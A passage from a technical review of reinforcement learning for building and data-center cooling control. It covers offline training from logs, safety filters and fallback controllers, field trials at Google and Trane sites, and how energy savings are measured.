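These results are probably optimistic for a real building. The logs came from a trained policy with added noise, whereas a BMS normally records a building running under fixed rules. The group also tested the policy from every stage of training in the simulator and reported the best one, which an engineer with only logs cannot do. The discount factor of 0.9 also made the problem easier, because an error in the targets can grow about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold at 0.99. But at 0.9 the policy looks ahead less than two hours.

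### A year of trials in a working data center

Zhan and colleagues tested offline learning on real equipment, without a simulator, in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China. They had 20 months of logs for Room A (about 180,000 five-minute records) and 15 months for Room B (about 140,000). The setpoints of the existing PID loops rarely changed, so the logged fan speeds and valve openings covered a narrow range.

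Every five minutes, the policy reads about 80 measurements and sets the fan speed and chilled-water valve of each of the 11 air-cooling units, for 22 outputs in total. To avoid abrupt changes, the software averages each output with its previous four values.

The reward subtracts the cube of each fan speed, a charge for valve opening, and a temperature penalty for each sensor in the cold aisles, where servers draw in air:

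ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

The penalty is 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at the 25 °C limit and 2.13 at 27 °C. It starts to rise below the limit, so the learner gets a signal even if the logs contain almost no overheating. A similar penalty applies to the air leaving each cooling unit.

Before training the policy, the group trained a model of how the room responds. It links each sensor to its neighbors and to nearby cooling units. One part predicts the next change from the current state, and another works backward from the next state. The two predictions should be equal and opposite, a property that the paper calls time-reversal symmetry. Mixing warm and cold air is not reversible in practice, so this is better understood as a consistency check between the two predictions. The policy then maximizes

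λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − (disagreement between the two predictions)

The second term keeps the policy near logged actions, and the third discourages actions for which the model is inconsistent.

The trials ran from January to December 2024 and totaled more than 2,000 hours. The operator first let the policy control four units per room, then six, then all of them. The table shows the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

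| Control | Period | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing PID | Parts of two days in May | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| Policy, 4 units | Parts of three days in May | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| Policy, 6 units | Six days in September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Policy, all units | One day (A) or two days (B) in the fall | 3.4% | 4.9% |

This is a reduction of 14 to 21%. The cold aisles stayed below 25 °C throughout, and the group recorded no violations.

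In a longer comparison, the policy ran four units in Room B for 14 days, from June 17 to July 1, and PID ran them for the next 14 days. The policy's energy ratio was lower than PID's at every server load, and the gap was wider at high loads. Both controllers kept the cold aisles below 25 °C.

The 14 to 21% saving applies only to the air-cooling units, not to the chillers, pumps and towers. In the best run in Room A, it was about 5 kW in a room whose servers draw 578 kW. The policy also tended to open the water valves further while slowing the fans, which could have moved some of the energy use to the chilled-water plant. Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found that the pump speed and incoming water temperature stayed stable when the policy took over. They do not report chiller power, although the heat to remove was nearly the same.

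The evidence for the largest savings is weak because it compares runs in the fall with about 14 hours of PID control in May. The 14-day test is better evidence, but the two controllers ran in different two-week periods. Keeping the cold aisles below the temperature limit was also less demanding than it sounds, since PID had done so too.

Fan power varies with the cube of fan speed, so running the fans only about 5 to 8% slower cuts their power by 14 to 21%. This may explain why such narrow logs were enough, since the policy could save a useful amount of energy while staying close to what the old controller had done.

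### The same algorithms on real hardware

Operators will not let researchers test weaker algorithms on customers' servers, so Zhan and colleagues built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They collected 61 days of logs there, covering more varied loads and settings than in the commercial rooms, and lowered the cold-aisle limit to 22 °C. Each method controlled the room for six hours at each of three server loads.

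CQL, the best algorithm in the Hong Kong simulations, and a DDPG-based method trained on the same logs both let the cold aisle exceed its limit. Zhan and colleagues' own method had no violations and the best energy ratio at all three loads. It builds on the TD3+BC penalty, although TD3+BC had done worse than CQL in the Hong Kong study. The ranking of offline algorithms therefore depends on the plant and the details of the method. However, each test lasted only six hours, and the group had more reason to tune its own method than the ones it was compared with.

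In the test room, multiplying the temperature penalty by 5 or 10 changed the energy ratio only slightly and in no consistent direction. The ratio stayed between 29.4 and 31.0% at low load and between 26.1 and 27.5% at high load. In the Brussels house, by contrast, the comfort weight strongly affected energy use. Keeping the policy close to the logged data probably limits how much any reward, good or bad, can change it.

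### Choosing a policy without running it

Offline training produces many candidate policies, and the engineer has to choose one before deployment. The same gaps in the logs make that choice difficult. *Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning*, published by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, notes that building logs come from controllers that always act the same way in the same state and so cover few actions. Its method fits an approximate model of the building to the logs, runs each candidate policy in that model, and repeats the process on resampled logs to estimate the uncertainty. The study tested the method on ten policies in simulation. If a candidate takes actions unlike those in the logs, the model has little data for predicting their effects.

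The hotel study *From Data to Valves* also checks the critic by comparing its estimates with the sum of rewards that followed over long stretches of logged operation. In one replay, the critic still estimated −2 after 55,000 updates, while the real sum was about −30. If the average error exceeds 5, the study disregards any score based on the critic.

That controller trains every night at 2 am on a small computer in the hotel, using the day's records and older ones. To limit each change, it adds the penalty

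β · ((π(s) − a₀) / 0.10)²

where a₀ is the valve position that the currently installed policy would choose. A departure of 10 percentage points adds β to the penalty, and one of 20 points adds 4β. In a replay of 60 days of records, a version without this penalty drifted 49 to 90 points from the existing valve position. Each candidate also has to pass a test on Sundays kept out of training before it replaces the installed policy.

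The hotel's controller has run only in shadow mode, on 104 units since September 2026, and has no energy or comfort results yet. Its nightly data still comes from the old valve control, so it can't yet learn from the effects of its own decisions.

### Learning after installation

Learning from scratch on a working plant takes too long. Ding, Cerpa and Du (2023), in *Multi-zone HVAC Control with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long PPO took to learn to control a simulated five-zone office in Fresno, California, with a 15-minute step. PPO first beat the rule-based controller after 237,500 steps, or almost seven years of operation, and converged after 500,000 steps, or 14 years. The simulation used only January weather, so a real building with four seasons would probably take longer.

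**Planning with a learned model.** A controller needs less data to learn if it fits a model of the plant and tests actions on that model. An earlier method of this type outperformed the rule-based controller in the same office after 75,000 steps, or about two years. Ding and colleagues cut the data requirement to about a tenth of PPO's, which is still roughly 16 months. Most of that data can come from existing logs, so occupants are less exposed to a controller that is still learning. Ding and colleagues' system trains several neural networks to predict the next state and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. It then generates many random variations of a plan, averages them with more weight on those predicted to perform well, and carries out only the first action, as MPC does.

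Training more than one network helps because a single network's output doesn't show when it is unreliable. The group trained two otherwise identical networks with different starting values on the same 8,000 records, about 83 days of data. Both were accurate for the small temperature changes common in the logs, but they disagreed about large ones. An engineer can use such disagreement as a warning that an action lies outside the data.

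Ding and colleagues propose refitting the model every week on the latest two months of data, which takes about 25 minutes on a laptop. This keeps the model up to date as the plant changes, but by June the two-month window contains no summer weather. *Counter-Dyna* uses a related approach, Dyna, which alternates between fitting the building model on real data and training the policy in that model. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* reports a month-long run of a model-based learner in an occupied house.

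Engineers can also use imitation learning, which trains the network to copy the existing controller before the network takes over, usually by minimizing the squared difference between the network's actions and the logged ones. In theory, the plant then starts with roughly its old performance, and fine-tuning improves on it. Dey, Marzullo and colleagues, in *Reinforcement learning building control approach harnessing imitation learning*, found that this shortened training significantly and made a new learner behave less erratically. Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*, combined imitation with DRL in a real building.

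Fine-tuning is risky at first because copying trains only the actor. An untrained critic's first estimates are almost random, and following them can quickly undo what the actor copied. Engineers can reduce this risk by training the critic on the logs before fine-tuning and by keeping a penalty on each change, like the hotel's.

**Transfer between buildings.** A policy trained in one building can be the starting point in another. Coraci, Brandi and colleagues (2023), in *Online transfer learning strategy for enhancing the scalability and deployment*, combined this with imitation in simulation. The transferred controllers caused on average 50% less discomfort, measured as total temperature violations, than the rule-based controller and 80% less than a DRL controller that learned on site from scratch. These figures imply that learning from scratch caused about two and a half times as much discomfort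 as the rule-based controller. The transferred controllers cut electricity costs by 20 to 40%. They did slightly worse than a controller trained in advance in a simulator, but they required no building model.

In a later field test, described in *A scalable approach for real-world implementation of deep reinforcement learning controllers* (2025), Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues moved a controller from one real office to another and let it adapt there. They report energy savings of 6 to 40% and temperature control that was 30 to 50% better than the baselines, which were a DRL controller without pre-training, a rule-based controller and a PI controller. The ranges therefore combine comparisons with strong and weak baselines.

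Transfer depends on how similar the buildings are. When Taboga and colleagues ran general policies in 100 unfamiliar simulated houses, a few failed badly. Such a failure would happen on the first day, before any fine-tuning. Running the transferred policy in shadow mode first would reveal unusual actions without affecting the occupants.

### What logs leave out

Logs avoid simulator error, but they cover extreme conditions no better than a typical training simulation. They are also harder to extend, because an engineer can simulate more hot days but cannot add them to last year's records. Zhan and colleagues' logs span 15 to 20 months, so they include only one or two summers. They also contain few if any examples of overheating and none of future server loads.

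The penalties described above do not solve this problem. The term (π(s) − a)² applies only to states in the logs, because only those have a logged action to compare with. On an afternoon unlike any in the logs, the penalty does not keep the policy close to the old controller, and the policy's output is an extrapolation.

In familiar conditions, the same penalty limits how much a policy can save. At FLEXLAB, a policy that stayed close to the baseline would have kept the water near 6.7 °C and the outdoor damper near 20%. That would have avoided the hot-day failure but missed the saving on mild days. Offline learning therefore suits plants where small adjustments, such as slightly slower fans, are worth making, more than plants where nobody has tried the best strategy.

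Operators can make future logs more useful by having the existing controller vary its settings within safe limits. For example, if it picked one of four water temperatures at random each occupied hour on mild days, 30 such days with 16 occupied hours each would give about 120 hours of data at each temperature. Because the setting would no longer depend on how warm the room is, operators could also separate its effect from that of the room's warmth. The Hong Kong results support adding some variation, although they come from simulation.

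The remaining gap is in extreme weather, when experiments on the plant are least acceptable. A simulator can cover those conditions if engineers have checked its equipment limits, while logs cover ordinary operation. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* describes one such combination, a system that keeps policies trained offline in a pool with others and tests candidates in a digital twin of the data center before using them.

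## Limits, overrides and fallback controllers

A policy trained on a simulator, logs or both can still choose a bad action in conditions unlike those in its training data. Engineers therefore put ordinary software between the policy and the equipment. The simplest safeguards only limit which actions the policy can take. Stronger ones predict an action's effect and change the action if necessary, or take control away from the policy.

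### Ranges and rate limits

The easiest safeguard to add is a fixed range for each setpoint. In one chiller plant that Luo and colleagues ran, the learned controller could set each chiller's water temperature only between 4.4 and 11.1 °C and the flow of the condenser pumps only between 44 and 340 liters per second. It chose from a list of values within these ranges, so it could not go outside them.

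A command within a fixed range can still have a bad result. The 10 °C water that overheated the FLEXLAB office is well inside the range above. An engineer could narrow the range to settings that keep the room cool on the hottest day of the year, but that would rule out the warmer water that saved energy on mild days. A range that varies with the weather gives up less of that saving. At FLEXLAB, allowing 10 °C water only when the outdoor air was below, say, 24 °C would probably have prevented the failure and kept most of the saving.

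A rate limit caps how far a setpoint can move in one step. It reduces wear on the equipment and gives people time to notice a bad decision, but it also slows corrections. With a limit of 0.5 °C per five-minute step, lowering the water setpoint from 10 to 6.7 °C takes 35 minutes. Engineers can avoid this delay by limiting only moves in the risky direction. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), which uses a year of measurements from the Frontier supercomputer, goes further by proposing only very small adjustments that operators can audit.

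Limits on switching are harder for a learned controller to handle. Luo and colleagues' chillers could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the controller had to predict whether the others could carry the load for two hours. Its other decisions needed a forecast of only 5 to 15 minutes. They used hand-written rules to choose how many chillers to run and left the remaining settings to the learned model.

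### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

A filter uses a model of the plant to predict the result of each action. If the prediction breaks a limit, the filter replaces the action with the closest one that does not. It solves

minimize ½·‖a′ − a‖² subject to h(s, a′) ≤ T_max

where a is the policy's action, a′ the action that the equipment receives, s the current measurements, and h the temperature that the model predicts.

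Suppose the servers in a hall give off 100 kW, the temperature limit is 32 °C, and the policy's action is to supply 6 kg of air per second at 20 °C. Each kilogram of air absorbs about 1 kJ per degree, so the air warms by 100/6 = 16.7 °C and reaches 36.7 °C. The nearest safe action is about 7.7 kg/s at 19 °C, which brings the hall to 32 °C.

The nearest safe action does not necessarily use the least energy. In this example, the filter treats a change of 1 kg/s as equal to a change of 1 °C, and the extra airflow roughly doubles the fan power. Colder air at the original flow might have used less energy, but it would have been a larger change by the filter's measure.

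If the model is linear, the filter needs only a short formula:

a′ = a − g · (h(s, a) − T_max) / ‖g‖²

Here g lists how much each part of the action changes the predicted temperature. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) developed this approach for physical systems in general, using a model fitted to single logged steps. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) proposes a similar filter for data centers, based on thermodynamic models.

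Each extra kilogram per second of airflow cools a hall less than the one before. In the example, the linear formula gives 7.5 kg/s at 19.5 °C, which leaves the hall at 32.8 °C, so the filter allows an unsafe action.

Luo and colleagues searched for a safe action instead of correcting an unsafe one. Every five minutes, their software generated about 100,000 actions within the permitted ranges. Ten neural networks predicted each action's energy use and its effect on 24 limited quantities over the next 15 minutes. The software discarded an action if the average prediction plus one standard deviation crossed a limit. With a limit of 7.2 °C, for example, a predicted water temperature of 7.0 °C passes if the standard deviation is 0.1 °C and fails if it is 0.4 °C. In 95% of steps, the software then chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for uncertainty,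 and in the other 5% it explored.

### Checking each action in a digital twin

A filter usually predicts one or two temperatures, while a digital twin can simulate the whole plant. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (April 2026) presents a design in which software first updates the twin with the latest measurements. Several trained policies each propose an action, and the twin simulates all of them. The software replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one and selects the best. An engineer can then approve the action, change it or use a more conservative policy.

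The check is weaker if the policies were also trained in the twin, as in DCVerse. If the twin wrongly predicts that 10 °C water can cool a room on a hot day, the policy learns to choose that temperature and the action then passes the check. A separately built model, or a plain limit on the measured temperature, would be more likely to catch the error. It is also hard for the engineer to keep approving each decision, because a controller with a 15-minute step makes 96 a day.

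A group from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Alibaba tested the policies in simulation, using an EnergyPlus digital twin calibrated to a working data center with average errors between 0.5 and 2.9%. A policy that controlled only the air handlers cut power by 3.08% compared with standard rules, and one that also set the chilled-water temperature cut it by 4.09%. Both kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27 °C. The group used the twin to choose policies before installation and did not report running the full control loop on live equipment.

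The extra saving of about one percentage point depends on a small difference in the twin. The better policy chose colder water, which reduced pump power but raised chiller power. The twin's average error was 2.9% for pump power and 1.1% for chiller power. Some of that error cancels when both policies run in the same twin, but the result could still reverse in the real plant.

### Returning to the old controller

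The strongest safeguard is to stop the learned controller from running the equipment. In Luo and colleagues' plants, the old rules ran the equipment by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the building management system accepted the learned controller's setpoints. The plant automatically went back to the old rules if the controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. The researchers and the system's provider could also turn the controller off by hand.

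A fallback controller has to act early enough to keep the temperature within its limit. Suppose a room warms by 0.1 °C a minute, the software checks it every five minutes, and colder water takes 15 minutes to have an effect. The temperature can rise by another 2 °C after it crosses the trigger, so the trigger has to be 2 °C below the limit. But a policy that saves energy by running within 1 °C of the limit would activate the fallback constantly. At FLEXLAB, the safety rule took effect only after the room had been too warm for an hour.

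Missing data should also trigger the fallback. Luo and colleagues' software filled short gaps with a recent measurement, which is reasonable for a few minutes. A sensor that keeps reporting the same value is more dangerous, because its data appear to arrive normally. Their automatic checks found many such faults, but they discovered others only by watching the controller closely or after the plant had rejected the controller.

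Switching back to the old controller can also cause problems. If its integral terms keep growing while the policy runs the plant, its first commands may be extreme, like those of the heating loop that restarted after a night off. It also takes over the equipment in the state the policy left it. If the policy has just turned off a chiller, the two-hour switching limit can prevent the old controller from restarting it.

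Someone also has to decide when the policy may resume control. An automatic return can produce a cycle in which the policy overheats the room, the fallback cools it, and the policy takes over again. Luo and colleagues avoided this by requiring a person to switch the policy back on, but a brief fault at night then leaves the old rules in control until somebody notices.

### Reward penalties, filters and fallbacks compared

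*Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these safeguards in simulated data centers. A DDPG controller chose the temperature and flow of the supply air every 15 minutes. The hall's target temperature was 21 °C and its limit was 32 °C.

The group first tried a penalty in the reward for temperatures outside a narrow band. During 50 days of training, the controllers broke the limit more than 1,000 times, in some cases by more than 15 °C. Trying other targets between 20 and 24 °C did not solve the problem. With a penalty, the policy learns to avoid overheating only after overheating has happened, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a working data center.

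In Safari, their alternative, the policy first learns to imitate the logged actions of a conventional controller. This cut the time it needed to reach good performance from about 400 days to about 50. The policy then keeps learning while a filter like the one described above corrects its actions.

The filter predicts temperatures from a heat balance for the air in the hall. The group fitted this model only to logs of safe operation, and its average error on random test data, including unsafe states, was below 0.9 °C. A neural network reached an error below 0.5 °C when its training data included overheating, but it predicted unsafe states poorly when trained on safe logs alone.

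The table compares five methods over 50 days of training. Violation counts are percentages of the count with reward penalties alone, and violation size is the 75th percentile. One hall used chilled water and the other used direct expansion, in which refrigerant cools the air directly.

| Method | Violations, chilled water | Size | Violations, direct expansion | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalties only | 100% | 14.5 °C | 100% | 9.1 °C |
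| Fallback after a violation | 71% | 7.6 °C | 64% | 8.0 °C |
| Linear filter | 100% | 2.3 °C | 112% | 2.7 °C |
| Heat balance, settled temperatures | 91% | 1.5 °C | 138% | 2.4 °C |
| Heat balance, changing temperatures | 1% | 0.8 °C | 5.5% | 1.0 °C |

The fallback, which switched to the coldest air and the highest flow after each violation, reduced violations by only about a third. In the direct-expansion hall, two of the filters led to more violations than using no filter, although the violations were much smaller. This is probably because a filter moves each unsafe action exactly to the predicted limit, so a small model error can cause a violation. The model in the fourth row assumed that temperatures settle within each 15-minute step. The model in the last row calculated how they changed during the step, and that change alone removed almost all violations.

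Real server loads also change within a step, so the group tested a version that assumes the load will rise as steeply as it ever has from its current level, using records from a data center with 4,000 servers.

| Method | Total power (kW) | Violations | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 110.7 | not reported | not reported |
| Reward penalties only | 79.5 | 3,446 | 4.5 °C |
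| Safari | 81.3 | 42 | 0.7 °C |
| Safari with the steepest load rise | 82.2 | 18 | 0.3 °C |

The filter removed more than 99% of the violations and raised power by only 3.4%, which is small compared with the saving of about 26% over the conventional controller. That saving would probably be smaller in a real hall, since the conventional controller adjusted only the air temperature and not the airflow. Much of the saving also came from the servers, whose fans slowed in cooler air and whose power fell by more than 20% in the simulation.

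The heat balance treats the hall as one volume of well-mixed air. For a hall with hot spots, the group built a faster model from 96 airflow simulations and tested it on 299 simulated servers. The learned controller used 14% less power than PID control and almost always kept the temperature rise across the servers below its 20 °C limit. Without any safeguard, it saved about one percentage point more.

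Wang and colleagues do not promise zero violations, because the server load can rise faster than any forecast. As a last defense, they suggest a standby cooling unit that can send cold air directly to the hot zone. Their follow-up, *Phyllis* (2023), deals with plants that change over time and identifies adapting quickly within the temperature limits as the main deployment challenge.

### Google's data centers, 2016 to 2018

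Google has used a learned system on real cooling plants. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a version that only made recommendations. It used neural networks trained on past sensor data to predict the data center's average future power usage effectiveness (PUE). Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would stay within operating limits.

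In a live data center, the system cut cooling energy by 40% and PUE overhead (the part of PUE above 1) by 15%. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, a 15% cut in overhead would lower total energy use by about 1.6%. Evans and Gao show one typical day of testing but do not say how long the test lasted.

Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked for an automatic version. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the automatic version was running in several Google data centers. Every five minutes, a cloud system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of possible actions and sent its choice to the site.

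The AI control system has eight safeguards. Before an action reaches the equipment, the cloud system removes options with low confidence and checks the rest against the operators' limits. The local control system then checks the action against its own limits. While the plant runs, software monitors for violations and keeps the cloud and the site in constant contact. The other four are for leaving AI control: an automatic failover, a smooth transfer, the old rules as a backup, and a human override at any time.

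Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Operators had kept the system within a narrow operating range, which Gamble and Gao acknowledge reduced the possible savings. The comparison with past performance cannot separate the controller's effect from the effects of other changes at the sites. Gamble and Gao also do not report how often the safeguards acted, so it is unclear how much the plant depended on them.

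It is unclear whether this system used reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no primary source establishes that it was more than predictive control. The Google server-floor controller mentioned in the first section is a separate system. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, it used model predictive control with a linear model learned through limited, safe exploration.

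### Two chiller plants with Trane

The best public account of a learned controller on a large cooling plant is the 2022 paper by Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and Trane, a maker of building systems. In live tests of about three months each, their controller, BCOOLER, ran one chiller plant at a university and another at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules at the university and 13% less at the other site. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the baseline was stronger than in a typical plant. BCOOLER kept measurements within their limits about as often as the rules did. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, probably because the controller has fewer options when the plant is near full capacity. They might therefore be smaller over a full, hot summer.

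BCOOLER's first networks ignored the actions because Trane's rules had rarely varied their settings, so a network could predict energy use well from the weather and load alone. The group found this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. It then scored each new model on a few dozen such comparisons to decide whether the model could control the plant. To fix the problem, the group gave each part of the network fewer inputs and trained only on BCOOLER's own data, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much.

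Sensors caused another set of problems. In one case, the limit of 7.2 °C applied to the main supply thermometer, but the chiller's own thermometer read 1.1 °C higher. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 8.3 °C, which gave water at exactly 7.2 °C. This saved energy, but if a technician then recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setpoint would produce water 1.1 °C above the limit until the model adapted. Some sensors also used different units from the limits. Software that compares a limit of 45 °F with a reading in Celsius will never detect that chilled water is too warm.

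The limits took a long time to write down because building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but had never listed every rule. The group wrote 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements, some of which depended on several other readings. The tests were too short to remove one safeguard at a time, so they do not show which ones mattered.

There has been little public follow-up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the work as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues suggest training a controller on simulations of many different plants, then transferring what it learns to real ones. Members of the team took a first step in 2022 by publishing a simulator of industrial cooling systems.

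### When the safeguards run the plant

Frequent overrides reduce savings. If a policy uses 15% less energy than the old controller but the fallback runs the plant 60% of the time, the overall saving is about 6%. Frequent overrides can also hide a bad policy, because the rooms stay comfortable and the energy bill falls a little even when the policy is unfit to run the plant most of the time. If a sensor fault or a software update then disables the safeguard, nothing stops the policy's bad actions. Engineers can detect a bad policy by logging the action it requested, the action the equipment received and the reason for any difference.

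A filter can also mislead a policy that keeps learning. In the earlier example, the policy requested 6 kg/s of air at 20 °C, the equipment delivered 7.7 kg/s at 19 °C, and the hall stayed at its limit. If the training data record the requested action, the critic learns that 6 kg/s was enough. Recording the delivered action avoids this, but the policy may still keep making unsafe requests because the reward doesn't penalize them. A small penalty proportional to the size of each correction would discourage them. Wang and colleagues note that frequent interruptions by a fallback controller can also slow learning.

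*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* acknowledges that correcting a policy's actions can make it perform worse, because the corrected policy is no longer the one that training optimized. It therefore recommends testing policies in the digital twin and rejecting unsafe ones before installation, so that the filter rarely has to correct an action.

Limits can also be too tight. In some control steps, Luo and colleagues' filters removed every action and the old rules took over, which the group traced to limits that contradicted each other. The group also regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times, the rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if the limits had allowed it, and the group and Trane relaxed the limits in those cases.

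## How failures and savings are measured before and after installation

Safeguards limit the damage that a bad policy can do, but they can also hide it. Engineers therefore need tests of the policy itself, before and after it takes over the equipment. Naug and colleagues planned four stages for the liquid-cooling controllers that they trained on a digital twin of the Frontier supercomputer:

1. Train and test the controller in simulation, and build the limits that will block unsafe actions.
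2. Run it on a small physical cooling system.
3. Run it in shadow mode in a working data center, with its decisions logged but not carried out.
4. Let it run a non-critical part of the plant under supervision, then extend its control.

The group had reached only the first stage. All its results come from simulation, and it planned to run the physical test next.

### Tests in simulation

A simulation test needs at least two measures, because a controller can save energy by cooling badly. Naug and colleagues report cooling tower power and the share of time that groups of servers spent between 20 and 40 °C. The table compares four of their controllers on heat loads and weather not used in training.

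| Controller | Time within 20–40 °C | Tower power |
|---|---|---|
| Rules based on an industry guideline | 76.9% | 237 kW |
| Learned server cooling, no valve control | 64.9% | 218 kW |
| Learned server cooling with valve control | 77.1% | 217 kW |
| Final version, with learned tower control | 95.6% | 207 kW |

The second controller used 8% less tower power than the rules, but it left the servers outside their temperature range 35% of the time, against 23% under the rules. The rules are also a doubtful baseline, since few operators would accept 23%, even if part of it is only overcooling of idle servers. The public version of the simulator comes with data from a cold day, and the paper lists other weather and AI workloads as future work, so a controller that does well in this simulator could still fail in a heat wave.

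Results from different groups are hard to compare because most groups test on their own building models. *From Data to Valves* cites a 2023 statement by researchers that lists the absence of standard evaluation among ten open questions. BOPTEST is one attempt to standardize evaluation, using emulators with fixed test periods. These periods typically last two weeks, such as the fortnight around the year's highest heating load. Every controller is tested under the same weather, occupancy and electricity prices, and the software calculates energy use, cost, emissions and discomfort in the same way. But a fixed period is no longer a fair test once designers tune their controllers on it, and two weeks cannot cover all the conditions a building experiences in a year.

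A simulator can also run an ideal MPC, which has perfect information, to show how much room for improvement remains. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a learned controller that matched an ideal MPC's temperature control in simulation but used 29% more energy, a gap that a comparison with the old rules alone would not have shown.

Stress tests deliberately vary the conditions a controller faces. One study tested a trained controller in four scenarios with different weather, occupancy and temperature requirements. It saved between 5 and 12% of heating energy, so a designer who ran only one scenario could have misjudged the saving by a factor of two.

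Beyond these ordinary variations, equipment in real plants also breaks. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?* (Pritoni, Kim and colleagues) describes an MPC that ran a 5,600 m² office building in California. Compressors failed in two of its four rooftop units, and the controller kept the rooms comfortable by ventilating more at night. During a wildfire, staff closed the outdoor air dampers to keep smoke out, and the researchers had to add a "smoke mode" to the controller. They could do this quickly because an MPC plans again from its model at every step. A trained policy would probably need retraining, unless its designers had already simulated closed dampers and included the damper position as an input.

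Before installation, engineers can simulate events such as frozen sensors, equipment that doesn't respond to commands, and the hottest days on record. They should score the controller on its worst hours rather than its yearly average.

### Replay and shadow mode

In a replay test, engineers feed a building's past measurements to the policy and examine what it would have done. A computer can replay a year of five-minute records, about 105,000 decisions, in minutes. Replay is good at finding software faults, such as a temperature in the wrong unit, a gap in the data that produces an extreme action, or a schedule that shifts by an hour when the clocks change. Engineers can also check by hand the days when the policy differs most from the old controller.

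Shadow mode does the same with live data, so it also exposes late measurements, lost connections and unrecorded changes. The Berkeley group that ran the battery tests used it to show that two policies trained with different random seeds chose quite different setpoints.

Neither test can show how the plant would have responded. If the FLEXLAB policy had run in shadow mode on the hot day, the log would have recorded requests for 10 °C water while the room stayed cool, because the old controller was supplying water at 6.7 °C. An engineer might have questioned the requests, but the log would not have shown the room overheating. The policy would also never have received readings from an overheated room, which may have been the state it handled worst.

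For the same reason, shadow mode cannot measure savings. They have to be estimated with a model of how the plant would have responded. If a policy takes its previous action as an input, then in shadow mode that input is either the action the policy proposed, which was never carried out, or the one the old controller chose. Either may differ from the input the policy will receive once it is in control.

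The length of a test matters less than the weather it covers, because a month of shadow operation in April shows almost nothing about what a policy would do in August.

### Running the plant and watching it

The next step is to let the policy control a small part of the plant, as the operator of the Chinese data center did by starting with four cooling units per room. If the policy fails, the units still under the old controller can make up for some of the lost cooling. This also makes the test easier than full control, because those units may be compensating for the policy's mistakes throughout. Engineers can check for this by recording whether they work harder after the policy takes over.

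Once the policy runs the whole plant, operators can watch for several signs of trouble. The earliest is a set of measurements unlike the training data, which can appear before any room overheats. Software can flag each set that lies farther from the training data than 99% of those from ordinary simulated operation, so about 1% of time steps should be flagged during normal operation. If 20% are flagged in July, the policy is extrapolating on those steps, and operators should check its decisions or return the plant to the old controller.

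The next measure is how often filters and fallbacks override the policy. If they changed 2% of its actions in May and 10% in June, either the policy suits the new conditions badly or the plant has changed, even if the rooms are still comfortable. The logged reasons for the overrides help to distinguish these causes. If a faulty sensor triggered a hundred overrides, a technician needs to fix it, but if predicted overheating triggered them, the policy needs improvement.

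Time outside the limits gives the least warning because it measures the failure itself. Operators should record both the length and the severity of violations, because a total in kelvin-hours does not distinguish long, mild overheating from short, severe overheating, which is more dangerous in a server room. They also need to know how the old controller performed in similar weather, since it may have missed the limits on the hottest days too. They should count hours under the fallback controller separately, or the fallback's good control will make the policy look better.

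Energy use takes the longest to show whether a controller is working, because weather affects it more than the controller does. The usual remedy is to fit a line to the old controller's daily energy use against outdoor temperature. Suppose the line gives 200 kWh a day plus 30 kWh for each degree the daily average exceeds 15 °C. On a 25 °C day, it predicts 500 kWh. If the building uses 430 kWh that day under the learned policy, it has saved 14%.

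One day's difference in energy use proves little, because occupancy and sunshine also affect it. Operators have to track the difference over weeks. If the saving shrinks from 14% to 5% over a summer, the policy may be at fault, or the chiller may be dirty and would use more energy under any controller. Running the old controller again for a week or two helps distinguish these explanations.

### Why reported field savings are often too high

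Few published trials measure savings this carefully. The review by Khabbazi and colleagues found that 71% of its 104 field papers used protocols that may give unreliable results. Only 23 of the 206 tests in those papers used reinforcement learning and the rest used MPC, but both have the same measurement problems.

The review found that reported savings were higher in tests that used a simulated baseline, controlled only part of a building, or lasted less than a week. The table shows average energy savings, with the number of tests in parentheses.

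| Type of test | Homes | Commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Measured baseline | 23% (29) | 17% (66) |
| Simulated baseline | 34% (4) | 23% (14) |
| Whole building | 23% (20) | 13% (26) |
| Part of a building | 25% (9) | 27% (40) |
| A week or longer | 22% (16) | 15% (24) |
| Less than a week | 57% (4) | 41% (4) |

The averages give longer tests more weight. For example, a 60-day test that saves 10% and a 3-day test that saves 50% average 12%, not 30%. The review dropped tests with simulated baselines before comparing whole and partial buildings, then dropped most tests of small parts of buildings before comparing tests of different durations.

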